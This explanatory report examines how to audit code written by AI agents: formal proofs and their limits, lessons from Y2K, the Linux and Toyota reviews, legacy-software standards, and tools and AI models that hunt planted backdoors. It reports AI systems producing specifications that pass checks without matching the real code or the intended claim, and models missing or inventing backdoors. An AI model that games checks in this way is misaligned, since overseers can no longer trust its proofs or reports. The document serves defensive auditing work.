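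It did find two faults elsewhere. If a malformed ZIP file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The agents had proved nothing about the part of the program that reads ZIP files. The other fault was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The proofs relied on the unproven assumption that this code was correct.

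*We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reported five new vulnerabilities in three libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptographic software. Replying for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that its documentation needed to state precisely what the company had verified, against which specification and under which assumptions. Cryspen began revising the documentation that week. An auditor who hears that a component is "formally verified" should ask for the same details, then fuzz the parts the proof doesn't cover.

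### Could proof replace human review?

Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have a person review it. He imagines a developer stating what a program should do, and an AI system writing both the program and the proof. People could then skip reading the code, just as they skip reading the machine code a compiler produces. He accepts that someone would still need to check that the proved properties were the ones that mattered, which takes expertise and careful thought. But writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and he thinks AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. The translation might lose some meaning, but he considers that risk manageable.

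Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are more worried about that risk. They work for Runtime Verification, which has a commercial interest in the need for experts, but they have evidence for their view. They accept that the method finds bugs. With a couple of short prompts, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic had a model translate some of the company's code into Lean, and got 16 pull requests with fixes. But they argue that this doesn't show the code is correct, because the model wrote the translation, the specification and the proof.

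An AI's translation of code into a formal model may not match the code. In a test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned what was essentially a model from the appendix of a well-known paper on the general method. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. Nearly all such translations by leading AI models followed the formal language's rules, but they scored only about 46% on matching the real code.

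The specification may also fail to match what people meant. In another test, an AI system had to translate the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and a statement that starts from an impossible condition is true whatever follows it, so the false claim became provable and a proof checker would have accepted it. In a further study, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

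Those two tests used mathematics instead of software, so the error rates for an ordinary program could be quite different. But people who have used AI for proofs also report that a different part of the work is now the hardest. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions the proofs relied on was harder than producing the proofs, which Claude could do without much help.

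Part of the problem has good technical answers. Anthropic and Theorem avoided a loose translation by proving properties of the compiled program itself. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, tested the translation instead. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean, and tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. A different agent then had to accept the work. By November, the agents had completed 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

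Proofs also catch faults that ordinary review misses. Category Labs has been verifying the highest-risk parts of its blockchain software since early 2025. Through a proof about its code, it found a fault that Claude had missed when reviewing the same code. But the company warns that a proof about a design can miss faults if the finished program departs from that design.

Kleppmann is probably right that proof could replace much of the line-by-line reading. An auditor who could never read a million lines of code could read a few dozen properties and explain them in plain language to the people who run the business. The shop's support manager could then confirm that reset links should expire after an hour without understanding Lean.

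A missing property is harder to notice. If the list of properties covered emailed links but not links sent by text message, every proof could succeed while the old text-message links kept working. So someone who knows how customers use the shop would still have to check the list for gaps.

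## What have reviews of old software taught?

Long before AI agents wrote code, organizations had to examine programs that nobody fully understood. In the late 1990s, governments and companies around the world searched their old programs for one date-handling fault. Later reviews of the Linux kernel and of Toyota's throttle software were much smaller, but the reviewers faced questions closer to those an auditor of AI-written code would face.

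### One known fault in a great many programs

Programmers had long recorded years with two digits to save storage space. In 1999, a pension program could calculate the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 0 and get an age of −65.

The Year 2000 fault was easy to understand, but few organizations knew where all their software was. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, describes government systems that were 20 to 25 years old, poorly documented and written in many languages, some obsolete. GAO told agencies to begin with an inventory. For each system, they should record the owner, the programming language, the work it supported, the other systems it exchanged data with, and whether the source code and documentation still existed. GAO's later review, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000),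 reports that the official who led the effort said no federal agency had previously had a complete inventory of its information technology.

The next step was to rank the systems, because agencies might not have the time, money or staff to repair them all. GAO recommended ranking them by how badly a failure would disrupt the agency's work and how soon it was likely to happen. Some programs would fail well before 2000. For example, one that handled ten-year loans would run into the problem in 1990. The housing department ranked the connections between systems in a similar way, then tested the riskiest ones with current and future dates.

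GAO expected testing to take more than a year for the most important systems and to use over half the money. Testers had to look for mistakes in the repairs as well as for the original fault, and to check that repaired systems could still exchange data with other systems. Even then, GAO estimated that formal testing finds only about 80 to 90% of software errors. It therefore told agencies to plan how they would keep working if a system failed.

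In May 1997, 21% of the most important systems at the 24 largest federal agencies could handle dates from 2000 onward. By December 1999, 99.9% could, and most of the failures that followed were minor. A warning system for dangerous winds stopped working at eight sites for about two hours. Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from health care providers that had not updated their own software.

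An auditor of AI-written code could use the same inventory and ranking. An agent could compile much of the inventory, though someone who knows the business would have to decide which failures matter most. But the 99.9% figure measured progress against one known fault. An auditor who has to look for missing access checks, invented packages and faults nobody has thought of can't produce a comparable percentage.

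### Repair, replace or retire

Once an agency had found a faulty system, GAO gave it three choices: convert the existing program, replace it with a new one, or retire it. If the inventory showed that the source code was missing, programmers usually couldn't repair the program, so the agency had to replace or retire it.

The thorough way to fix the Year 2000 problem was to store every year with four digits, which meant changing the programs and all their old data. A quicker way was to add a rule that years from 00 to 49 belonged to the 2000s and the rest to the 1900s. This left the data unchanged, but the program would fail again in 2050. If only one of two systems used the new format, programmers could add a "bridge", a small program that converted dates between them.

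Replacing an old program avoids the need to understand every line of its code, but the new program may lack undocumented behavior that people relied on. AI agents have made replacement much cheaper, but this risk remains, as the gaps in Shafique and colleagues' rebuilt `make` showed.

Replacing unread AI-written code with more of the same would also leave the auditor with the same problem, unless the company kept better specifications and records the second time. Repair is more attractive if the fault is small and well understood, as in the online shop, where the order page needed only an ownership check. Agents make it easy to add features, and the company can also delete any that nobody uses instead of paying to audit them.

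### Was the money well spent?

On January 1, 2000, John Koskinen, who led the US effort on the Y2K problem, estimated that the world had spent $200 billion on it, half of that in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). Federal agencies had spent more than $8.5 billion. In testimony also titled *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, GAO gave an early federal estimate of only $2.3 billion. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* cites higher worldwide estimates, from about $300 billion to $500 billion.

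The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* that the threat was real and the spending necessary, although it acknowledged that the computer chips built into other equipment had failed less often than predicted. But the economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected.

The two sides can't settle this by counting failures, because a small number could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was never great. Critics note that some countries and many small businesses did little and still had few serious problems. But they may have benefited from software others had repaired, and they could copy known solutions if something broke. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and almost nobody had seriously studied whether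 the benefits were worth the cost.

He does mention a US report that claimed success for the repairs overall but concluded that "fix on failure", waiting for something to break and then repairing it, had been right for small businesses. This is sensible if failures are obvious, harmless and easy to reverse. The shop could reasonably wait for customers to complain about a badly worded email, but not about the missing access check, because customers may never find out that somebody else has read their orders.

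### Rechecking changes from a source that lost trust

The Year 2000 teams knew what kind of fault they were looking for, but the Linux kernel developers who wanted to check code in April 2021 knew only who had submitted it.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel developers several patches under false names, some of them deliberately flawed, to see whether reviewers would notice. In April 2021, a researcher at the university sent more poor-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment and asked his colleagues to stop accepting the university's work. The new patches had actually come from an experimental static analysis tool, according to an LWN article quoted by destinyland in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, later asked whether the university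 was owed an apology, since there had been no deception that year.

In 2021, Linux kernel developers began rechecking everything the University of Minnesota had contributed. *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (Kroah-Hartman, 2021) proposed undoing 190 changes that looked easy to remove and set aside 68 others for manual review. But most of the changes were supposed to fix bugs, so removing them all would have brought many bugs back.

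Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued in the comments about how to handle the suspicious changes. One wanted to remove every change until somebody had cleared it. Another replied that nobody could blindly remove 400 of them. The kernel developer Ted Ts'o explained there that reviewers looked at each proposed removal and kept the original change if it was valid. If the change was wrong, they removed it and, where necessary, added a correct fix.

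The reviewers also had to find all the changes. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), describes searching the commit history for university email addresses, then for other addresses that the same researchers had used. The board found 435 commits, which it sorted as follows.

| Result of the re-review | Commits |
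|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Removed after the re-review, usually with a proper repair added | 39 |
| Faulty, but already repaired or removed | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code was gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group, with no obvious problems | 9 |
| Faulty, and removed at the author's request | 1 |

One of the 39 was correct. It came from the 2020 experiment, and the developers removed it because the researchers had used a false name. That leaves 64 commits, about 15%, that were faulty when the kernel developers accepted them. Other developers had already dealt with 25 of these during their normal work, but 39 were still there.

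Many of the faults were minor. Kroah-Hartman (2021) explains each removal in *"Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review*. One commit checked for a situation that could never arise, and another added a useless error message. A third, meant to stop a program from wasting memory, made an existing fault easier to exploit. In 31 cases, the developers replaced the faulty repair with a correct one because the original problem was real.

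Gunthorpe (2021), another kernel developer, was not surprised by the mistakes. He wrote that people who run static analysis tools can point to possible problems but usually lack the detailed knowledge to fix them, and can rarely test their patches. Agents can run tests, which should help, but auditors should still check repairs as carefully as new features, given the patch that made an existing fault worse.

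The board also looked at the patches from the 2020 experiment and found that reviewers had rejected or ignored every faulty one. They accepted only the correct one, which the researchers had mistakenly thought was faulty. The board concluded that the kernel's review process had worked. This is encouraging but rests on a handful of patches, and the same process had accepted more than 60 patches with apparently unintentional faults.

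The re-review took about two weeks. The board thanked 85 developers by name, roughly one for every five commits, but did not report how many hours they spent. When the repairs were ready, Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *Char/misc driver fixes for 5.13-rc3*, also thanked more than 80 people for helping with "this mess". Their job was easier than many auditors' would be, because most of the changes were small and people who maintained the surrounding code could judge them. By contrast, the 802 developers whom He and colleagues studied may together have opened more than 1,000 pull requests every working day.

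If a company learned that a particular AI model often made a serious mistake, it might similarly need to find everything the model had written. The kernel developers' experience suggests that it would miss some changes. Even after their search, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) named another address, from which a visiting student had sent four patches. Tracing an AI model's changes could be harder, because researchers have names and email addresses, while many commits made with AI tools don't mention the tool.

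### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle software

The kernel developers could usually agree on whether a change was correct, but the engineers who examined Toyota's throttle software reached conclusions that seemed to contradict each other.

After many drivers reported that their Toyotas had sped up on their own, Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to look for an electronic cause, and NHTSA brought in engineers from NASA. In these cars, the accelerator pedal signals a computer that controls how far the throttle opens, and so how much air the engine gets. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Results from NHTSA-NASA Study of Toyota Acceleration Problem* (2011) describes a ten-month study of the electronics, interference from outside signals, and the software.

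NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) gives the results of the investigation into unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles, and a separate 134-page NASA appendix covers the software. The engineers ran static analysis tools on more than 280,000 lines of code, modeled parts of the system, and tested cars. Michael Kirsch, who led the work at NASA, said in a U.S. Department of Transportation statement that they had found no evidence that an electronic fault had caused large unintended accelerations. The known causes were sticking pedals and pedals that got trapped, for example under a floor mat.

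Michael Barr, an expert on software built into machines, later led a team that examined Toyota's code on behalf of people suing the company. In October 2013, he told a jury in Oklahoma that the software was defective and had probably caused a 2007 crash that killed one woman and injured another. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. The company settled before the jury decided further damages.

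| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did an electronic fault explain the reported incidents? | Was the software defective, and did it probably cause this crash? |
| Time | 10 months for the whole study | About 18 months, mainly on the software |
| Who asked for the work | NHTSA, at the request of Congress | Lawyers for people suing Toyota |
| Conclusion | No evidence of an electronic cause | Defects that could open the throttle, and probably did |

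The teams disagreed partly because they had different information about the system. According to Barr, Toyota had told NASA that the main chip's memory could detect and correct errors, but the 2005 Camry's memory could not. Toyota had also estimated that the program used at most 41% of the stack, a part of the memory that holds temporary data. Barr's team calculated 94%, without counting some functions that could use still more. A program that runs out of stack space may overwrite other important data. Barr also said that his team had the code for a second chip, which was meant to catch errors in the first, and that NASA had not examined this code.

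Barr's team showed that a single memory error could stop a task that controlled the throttle. When engineers deliberately stopped this task in test cars, the throttle could stay open, and the safety features did not always activate. This showed that the software could fail in this way, but Barr had no direct evidence that it had done so in the 2007 crash, and he argued that such a failure would leave no record. The jury heard from experts paid by each side and had to decide only what was more likely than not.

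The findings are easier to reconcile than the public statements. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, as saying there was no electronic cause, "Period." The engineers were more careful. Emison (2011), a lawyer, quotes their warning that no reasonable amount of testing could prove the system free of errors, so the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". The National Academies' *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* also describes the study's purpose as limited. NHTSA wanted to know what to do next, and whether the cars might contain an unknown electronic defect that deserved a formal investigation.

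Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of NHTSA, complained that the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how the engineers had reached their conclusions.

An auditor of AI-written code could easily end up in NASA's position if she accepts a company's description of its systems without checking it. An agent may have written that description based on the same mistaken assumptions as the code. Her report should state which question she tried to answer, which code she did not see, and which facts she took from the company. Otherwise, a client may conclude that the code has no faults because she found none, as LaHood did.

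### Recording what old code does

Neither Toyota review required anyone to change the software. When developers have to change old code they don't understand, they often start by writing characterization tests, which record what the code does now. The programmer Michael Feathers popularized the method in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004).

Suppose the online shop has a function that calculates delivery charges, and nobody knows all its rules. A developer can write a characterization test like this:

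1. She calls the function for a three-kilogram parcel and writes a test that expects a charge of zero, which she knows is probably wrong.
2. The test fails and reports that the actual charge was $6.50.
3. She changes the test to expect $6.50, and it passes.
4. She repeats this for heavier parcels, foreign addresses, empty orders and any lines of code that no test has reached yet.

If a later change makes the three-kilogram parcel cost $7.50, the test fails and the developer can ask whether the new price was intended. The method is especially useful before replacing a program, because she can run the same tests on the old and new versions. Such tests might have revealed some of the features missing from the rebuilt `make` if the agents had been allowed to run the original.

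A characterization test checks that a program still does what it does now, on the assumption that this behavior is worth keeping for the time being, whereas an ordinary test checks what the program should do. If the developer wrote a characterization test for the shop's text-message links, it would record that an old link still works, and it would fail once somebody fixed that fault. An auditor should therefore keep characterization tests separate from tests based on real requirements, and shouldn't count them as evidence that the code is correct.

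Agents could write large numbers of characterization tests, since the expected answers come from running the program. Some functions are harder to test this way because their results depend on the time, a random number or another company's service. The developer has to hold these values constant first, perhaps with a mock, and an unrealistic mock could hide a fault.

The recorded results may also help people who can't read code. The shop's delivery manager might not understand the function, but could look through a table of 200 parcels and notice that deliveries to Norway are free.

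### Safety standards for software without records

Manufacturers of safety equipment sometimes want to use old software that wasn't developed under the rules they now have to follow. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has published standards for the evidence they need instead.

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Its second edition, from 2010, offers three ways to justify the use of existing software in a safety function:

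- Route 1S is for software whose developers followed the standard from the beginning.
- Route 2S is for software that has been proven in use.
- Route 3S is an assessment of software whose development did not comply with the standard.

Besides a long period without complaints, Route 2S requires that the software have a limited and clearly specified purpose and that the evidence concern a particular version. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough, and the manufacturer must have had an effective way to learn about failures. The amount of use required can also be very large. By the calculation used earlier for test results, 99% confidence in less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours would take about 46 million hours without such a failure, or 1,000 devices running for more than five years. Even that much use would provide little evidence about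 a hidden function that ordinary users never trigger.

Much AI-written code does not meet these conditions, at least when it is new. It could still fail to meet them later, because a company that changes its software every day has little experience with any particular version.

Route 3S requires the manufacturer to produce the evidence that the original developers did not. The manufacturer must specify what the software has to do in its new setting as precisely as the standard would require for new software, and document the design. It must also test and review all parts of the design and code, identify the credible ways the software could fail, and deal with each one. If the software has functions that the new system doesn't need, the manufacturer must show that they can't interfere with safety.

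This is probably the more realistic route for code that agents have already written. It may also be expensive, since the company would have to review all the code it didn't read when the agents wrote it. Proofs and AI-assisted review could supply some of the evidence, but the manufacturer would still have to convince an assessor that this evidence was good enough.

A 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, the 2006 standard for medical device software, added rules for legacy software. The standard defines this as software that a manufacturer lawfully put on the market and still sells, but that lacks enough evidence that its development followed the current rules.

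The manufacturer first examines reports of incidents and near misses, and works out how continued use could harm someone. It then compares the records it has with those the standard requires. It decides which missing documents to produce by considering how much each one would reduce the risk, though it must at least have records of tests on the whole software system. Finally, it makes a plan to fill the important gaps and writes down why continued use is justified.

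This is a helpful way to think about missing records when an audit has a limited budget. The online shop might write a precise specification for its password resets and payments, but not for the page that shows its opening hours. However, a manufacturer can't use these rules for a new device whose code agents wrote last month, because the device has never been on the market.

The standard also covers "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, which includes generally available software not made specifically for medical devices and older components without adequate development records. If a component's failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must state what it needs the component to do and what hardware and software the component requires. The manufacturer must also identify the exact version and consider whether its known faults could contribute to a dangerous situation.

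An agent-written component without adequate records might fit the second part of the definition. But under the 2015 amendment, a manufacturer can't treat a medical device's entire software system as SOUP, so the normal rules still apply even if the records for the whole system are missing. Committees have been revising both IEC standards, so an auditor should check which edition a regulator or contract requires.

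### Where the comparison with AI-written code fails

Old software has usually been in use for years. By the time the Year 2000 teams arrived, a payroll program might have paid thousands of people every month for two decades. Those people would have noticed most of the mistakes in their pay, and programmers would have fixed many of them. AI-written code may have been in use for only a few weeks when an auditor first sees it.

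Years of use help an auditor tell which behavior people depend on, though they don't reveal every fault, as the old vulnerabilities in Firefox show. If a strange rule in the payroll program had survived since 1980, there was a fair chance that somebody needed it. Code that an AI wrote last month has no such history, so a strange rule in it may be there for no reason, and keeping it just in case could be a mistake.

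Reviewers of old software can also ask some of the people who wrote it. During the Year 2000 repairs, according to GAO, the US government let agencies rehire retired employees without the usual reduction in their pay or pension. A retired programmer might remember that a rule came from a court case or from a union agreement that nobody had filed with the code. When agents have written the code, an auditor can ask the person who instructed them, but that person may never have known about the rule.

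In other ways, recent AI-written code is easier to examine. The source code normally still exists, in a language that current tools support, and Git may hold every commit. Some Year 2000 teams had a working program but no source code.

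## Would a planted backdoor be found afterwards?

A backdoor is harder to find than the mistakes that reviewers of old software were mostly looking for, because whoever planted it wanted the program to behave normally for everyone else. A few real cases show how hidden functions have been found, and researchers have planted backdoors to measure how many a tool or an AI agent can find.

### Three hidden functions that came to light

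InterBase, a database program sold by Borland, needed special access to the database that stored its users' passwords, so Borland's engineers wrote a fixed account name and password into the code. Starkey's *The Borland Back Door* (2001) explains that anyone who knew them could read or change everything in any InterBase database. Borland's own maintainers, not an intruder, planted the account, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001). Starkey and CERT date the account to 1994, while FreeBSD's *interbase contains remote backdoor* (2001) dates it to 1992.

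Borland published the source code in July 2000. About five months later, in the week before Christmas, a developer working on Firebird, a new database program based on that code, stumbled on the account and raised the alarm. Starkey, who wrote an emergency repair, thought that any programmer who knew there was a backdoor could find it in the source in about five minutes. The code also contained a hidden function that could delete a database while the server was running. The engineer who wrote that function had explained it in a signed and dated comment.

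Volkswagen deliberately hid a function in the emissions software of its diesel cars, though it was not a backdoor because it gave nobody access to anything. The function detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The official tests could not reveal this, because the cars behaved properly during them. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, regulators began investigating after researchers at West Virginia University raised questions about the cars' emissions. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained the software, after selling about 482,000 of them in the United States since 2008.

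In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later searched for the function in firmware, the software built into the cars' engine computers. Their static analysis tool examined 924 versions and found a likely match in 406 of them, covering eight years. In 333 of those, at least part of the test recognition was switched on. The tool took less than two minutes per version on average, but the researchers had already worked out by hand what to look for. They also found a different function of this kind in a Fiat by hand, and left detecting it automatically to future work.

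XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems use. In early 2024, Andres Freund, a developer but not a security researcher, noticed that logging in to some of his test systems over a network was unusually slow, with a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A tool that checks how programs use memory was also reporting errors. Freund (2024) describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* how he traced both problems to a backdoor in XZ Utils.

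*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first release with the backdoor to February 24 and Freund's public warning to March 29. He had written to Debian, a widely used version of Linux, on March 27, according to Red Hat, another Linux supplier. Few systems had installed the affected releases by then, apart from those running test versions of Linux.

| Hidden function | Time until the public learned of it | First clue |
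|---|---|---|
| InterBase account | At least six years | A developer came across it in newly published source code |
| Volkswagen emissions software | About seven years | Outside researchers measured the cars' emissions |
| XZ Utils backdoor | About five weeks | Logins took half a second longer |

In two of these three cases, the first clue was the software's behavior, and someone examined the code only afterwards. None of the three discoveries began with an audit of the code for hidden functions.

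The table includes only backdoors that people found, so it can't show what share are eventually found or whether most are found within a few years. It probably overrepresents backdoors that had a visible side effect or were in code that somebody later had another reason to read.

### ROSA: similar inputs with different effects

Researchers can measure a detection rate if they know where the backdoors are. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) did this with ROSA, a tool based on fuzzing. An ordinary fuzzer mainly watches for crashes, and a working backdoor doesn't cause one, so ROSA looks for a different sign.

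The idea is that similar inputs should have similar effects. If a file server receives a thousand wrong passwords, it should refuse them in much the same way. If one makes the server start another program instead, an auditor should find out why.

ROSA observes these effects through system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. It works in four steps:

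1. It fuzzes the program for about a minute and saves inputs that take different routes through the code. Very few inputs trigger a backdoor, so this short run will probably record only normal behavior.
2. It fuzzes the program again, this time for hours.
3. For each new input, it finds the saved input that took the most similar route, and compares the kinds of system calls that the two inputs caused.
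4. If the system calls differ, it reports both inputs and the difference, and a person checks whether there is an innocent explanation.

ROSA compares two routes by counting the jumps between pieces of code that one input took and the other didn't. Suppose a new input took jumps 1, 2, 3 and 4. Saved input A took jumps 1 and 3, so it differs by two. Saved input B took only jump 2, so it differs by three. A is closer, so ROSA compares the new input with A. If the new input made the program open and read a file, while A only made it open one, ROSA reports the new input as suspicious.

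The researchers tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were real, from router software and from attacks on the open-source programs PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The other ten were artificial, and most came from a researcher who had not worked on ROSA. ROSA ran ten times on each backdoor, for eight hours each time, and ten more times on one of them with different starting inputs.

ROSA found every backdoor at least once, and the successful runs took an hour and a half on average, but 24 of the 180 runs failed. ROSA never found the backdoor in a Belkin router with the standard starting inputs, but it succeeded in seven of ten runs after the researchers supplied inputs aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses. ROSA missed a backdoor only in runs where the fuzzer never triggered it.

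The false alarms were manageable, since a person had to check an average of seven reports per program, at about two minutes each. In one real case, the suspicious input made a file server open a command line with full control of the computer, which a file server has no reason to do. Stringer, an older tool that looks for suspicious pieces of text in a program, found only four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

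These are good results, but they don't show that ROSA would find 87% of backdoors in general. The researchers tested only seventeen, and they left out the XZ Utils backdoor because a fuzzer could not have triggered it in a reasonable time. ROSA currently works only on Linux programs for x86 processors.

The reports also need someone who knows how the program should behave, and there may be no such person if agents wrote the code and nobody has read it.

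### LILY: comparing a new version with the old one

An auditor can sometimes use an older version of the program to judge what is normal. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, present LILY, which checks whether a change to a program has added a backdoor. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and raises an alarm only if an input meets two conditions:

- The input causes a combination of system calls that the new version doesn't produce on a collection of ordinary test inputs.
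- The old version doesn't produce that combination on the same input.

The first condition filters out legitimate new features that the ordinary inputs already use, and the second filters out unusual behavior that predates the change.

The researchers tested LILY on 13 open-source programs, running it 20 times on each change. They planted the backdoors in single commits and in whole releases, which can combine years of work.

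| | Single commits | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored changes | 13 | 50 |
| Runs that detected the backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Harmless changes | 432 | 50 |
| Runs that raised a false alarm | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

LILY detected every backdoored change in at least one of its 20 runs. Its detection rate for releases ranged from 100% for seven programs to about 40% for three others. The researchers attribute the low rates to older releases whose fuzzing entry points were still at an early stage. Of the 43 false alarms for releases, 40 came from a single sound library.

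Both conditions were needed to keep false alarms low. With only the first, false alarms rose to 14% of runs on harmless commits and 20% of runs on harmless releases. With only the second, they rose to 10% and 58%. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% is low enough for everyday use at many companies, though a company that accepts 1,000 changes a day might still get about two false alarms daily.

LILY also shows which lines to read. In 2011, attackers replaced the file server vsFTPd with a backdoored version. The two releases differed by 1,407 lines in five files, which LILY narrowed down to seven lines in one file. Across all the programs, its reports averaged 12 lines or fewer, even when the releases differed by two million lines.

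Kokkonis and colleagues state, however, that LILY detects only backdoors that future commits or releases introduce, not those already in the codebase when a project starts using it. If the old version already has the backdoor, both versions respond to the trigger in the same way, and LILY treats that response as harmless. The researchers recommend auditing the existing code once with a tool such as ROSA, then using LILY for later changes.

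An auditor who arrives after agents have written a million lines can't use LILY's 90% to estimate what share of backdoors she would find, because that figure comes from checking each change as it arrives against an earlier version without the backdoor. ROSA's results are closer to her situation, but ROSA takes hours per program instead of ten minutes and leaves more false alarms for people to check.

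### BinaryAudit: AI agents and compiled programs

An AI agent can look for a backdoor by reading the program instead of waiting for an input to trigger it. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues tested this for the software company Quesma in February 2026, in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. In their benchmark, BinaryAudit, agents search compiled programs without the source code.

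When a compiler turns source code into machine code, most names and much of the structure disappear, so a function called `check_password` may become an unnamed block of instructions. The agents had Ghidra and Radare2, two free tools that turn machine code back into something like source code. But the reconstructed code has made-up names and is much harder to follow than the original.

The researchers added backdoors to four open-source network programs, including a web server and a program for remote logins. In most tasks that used the backdoored programs, an agent had to detect the backdoor and give its location. Other tasks used clean versions of the programs to measure false alarms.

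In one successful case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It identified a library in the server that could run operating-system commands, found the function that ran them, and traced the commands to an undocumented part of a web request.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function but decided it was probably a normal feature. The model never checked where the command came from, which would have shown that anyone on the network could send one. A person reading the same code might also have assumed it was legitimate, but the researchers considered this backdoor embarrassingly obvious.

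Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives scores for 26 models. The best detection rate was 49%, and false-alarm rates differed widely even among models with similar detection rates.

| Model | Backdoors found | Clean programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort | 46% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 also found 49%. In the February results, models wrongly reported a problem in 28% of the tests on clean programs. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, described a backdoor in the code for one of a server's settings. According to its report, the server would run any text a user entered there, but the source code only reads a number.

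The 0% false-alarm rate for GPT-5.2 Codex is uncertain because the benchmark has few clean programs. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5*, the results page for an older model, lists at least seven tests on clean programs, with about three runs per task. If GPT-5.2 Codex had 21 such runs, it would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms even if its true false-alarm rate were 13% (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05).

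Current models may do considerably better than these scores. The record on Quesma's timeline rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, and the Mythos models that searched Firefox came out after that. But progress was uneven even among the models in the table. GPT-5.4 found only 18% at its highest effort setting, far fewer than GPT-5.2 Codex, so an auditor should look for results on the exact model and setting she plans to use.

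The test was harder than many audits because the agents didn't have the source code, which a company can normally give its auditor. But Grabowski and colleagues made the test easier by doing little to disguise the backdoors, and thought a skilled person could have spotted them relatively easily. Most of the programs were well-known ones written by people, so the results don't show how well agents would find a backdoor in a large codebase that other agents wrote.

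### What these rates mean for 1,000 programs

With a detection rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, most alarms would be false because backdoors are rare. Suppose an auditor has to check 1,000 programs, and five of them contain a backdoor, an invented figure that is probably too high for ordinary business software.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates, the model would find 5 × 0.49 = 2.45 of the backdoors, or about two or three. It would also wrongly flag 995 × 0.17 ≈ 169 of the clean programs. The auditor would have about 172 alarms to investigate, and the chance that any one of them was real would be

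2.45 / (2.45 + 169.15) ≈ 1.4%

A better detection rate would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the model found all five backdoors, that share would be only about 3%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, as the table shows with the detection rate held at 49%.

| False-alarm rate | Clean programs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 169 | 1.4% |
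| 1% | 10 | 20% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 99.6% |

Grabowski and colleagues suggest a false positive rate below 0.001% for practical use, since most software is safe. The last row uses that limit.

The auditor would also learn little when the model did not flag a program. Two or three of the roughly 828 unflagged programs would still have a backdoor, or about one in 325, compared with one in 200 among all the programs before the search. That improvement is not enough for her to tell a client that a program is safe.

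The calculation assumes that the auditor takes every alarm equally seriously. In practice, she could ask the agent to demonstrate each backdoor it reports, much as Mozilla's agents had to produce test cases. But this would not help her find backdoors the agent had missed.

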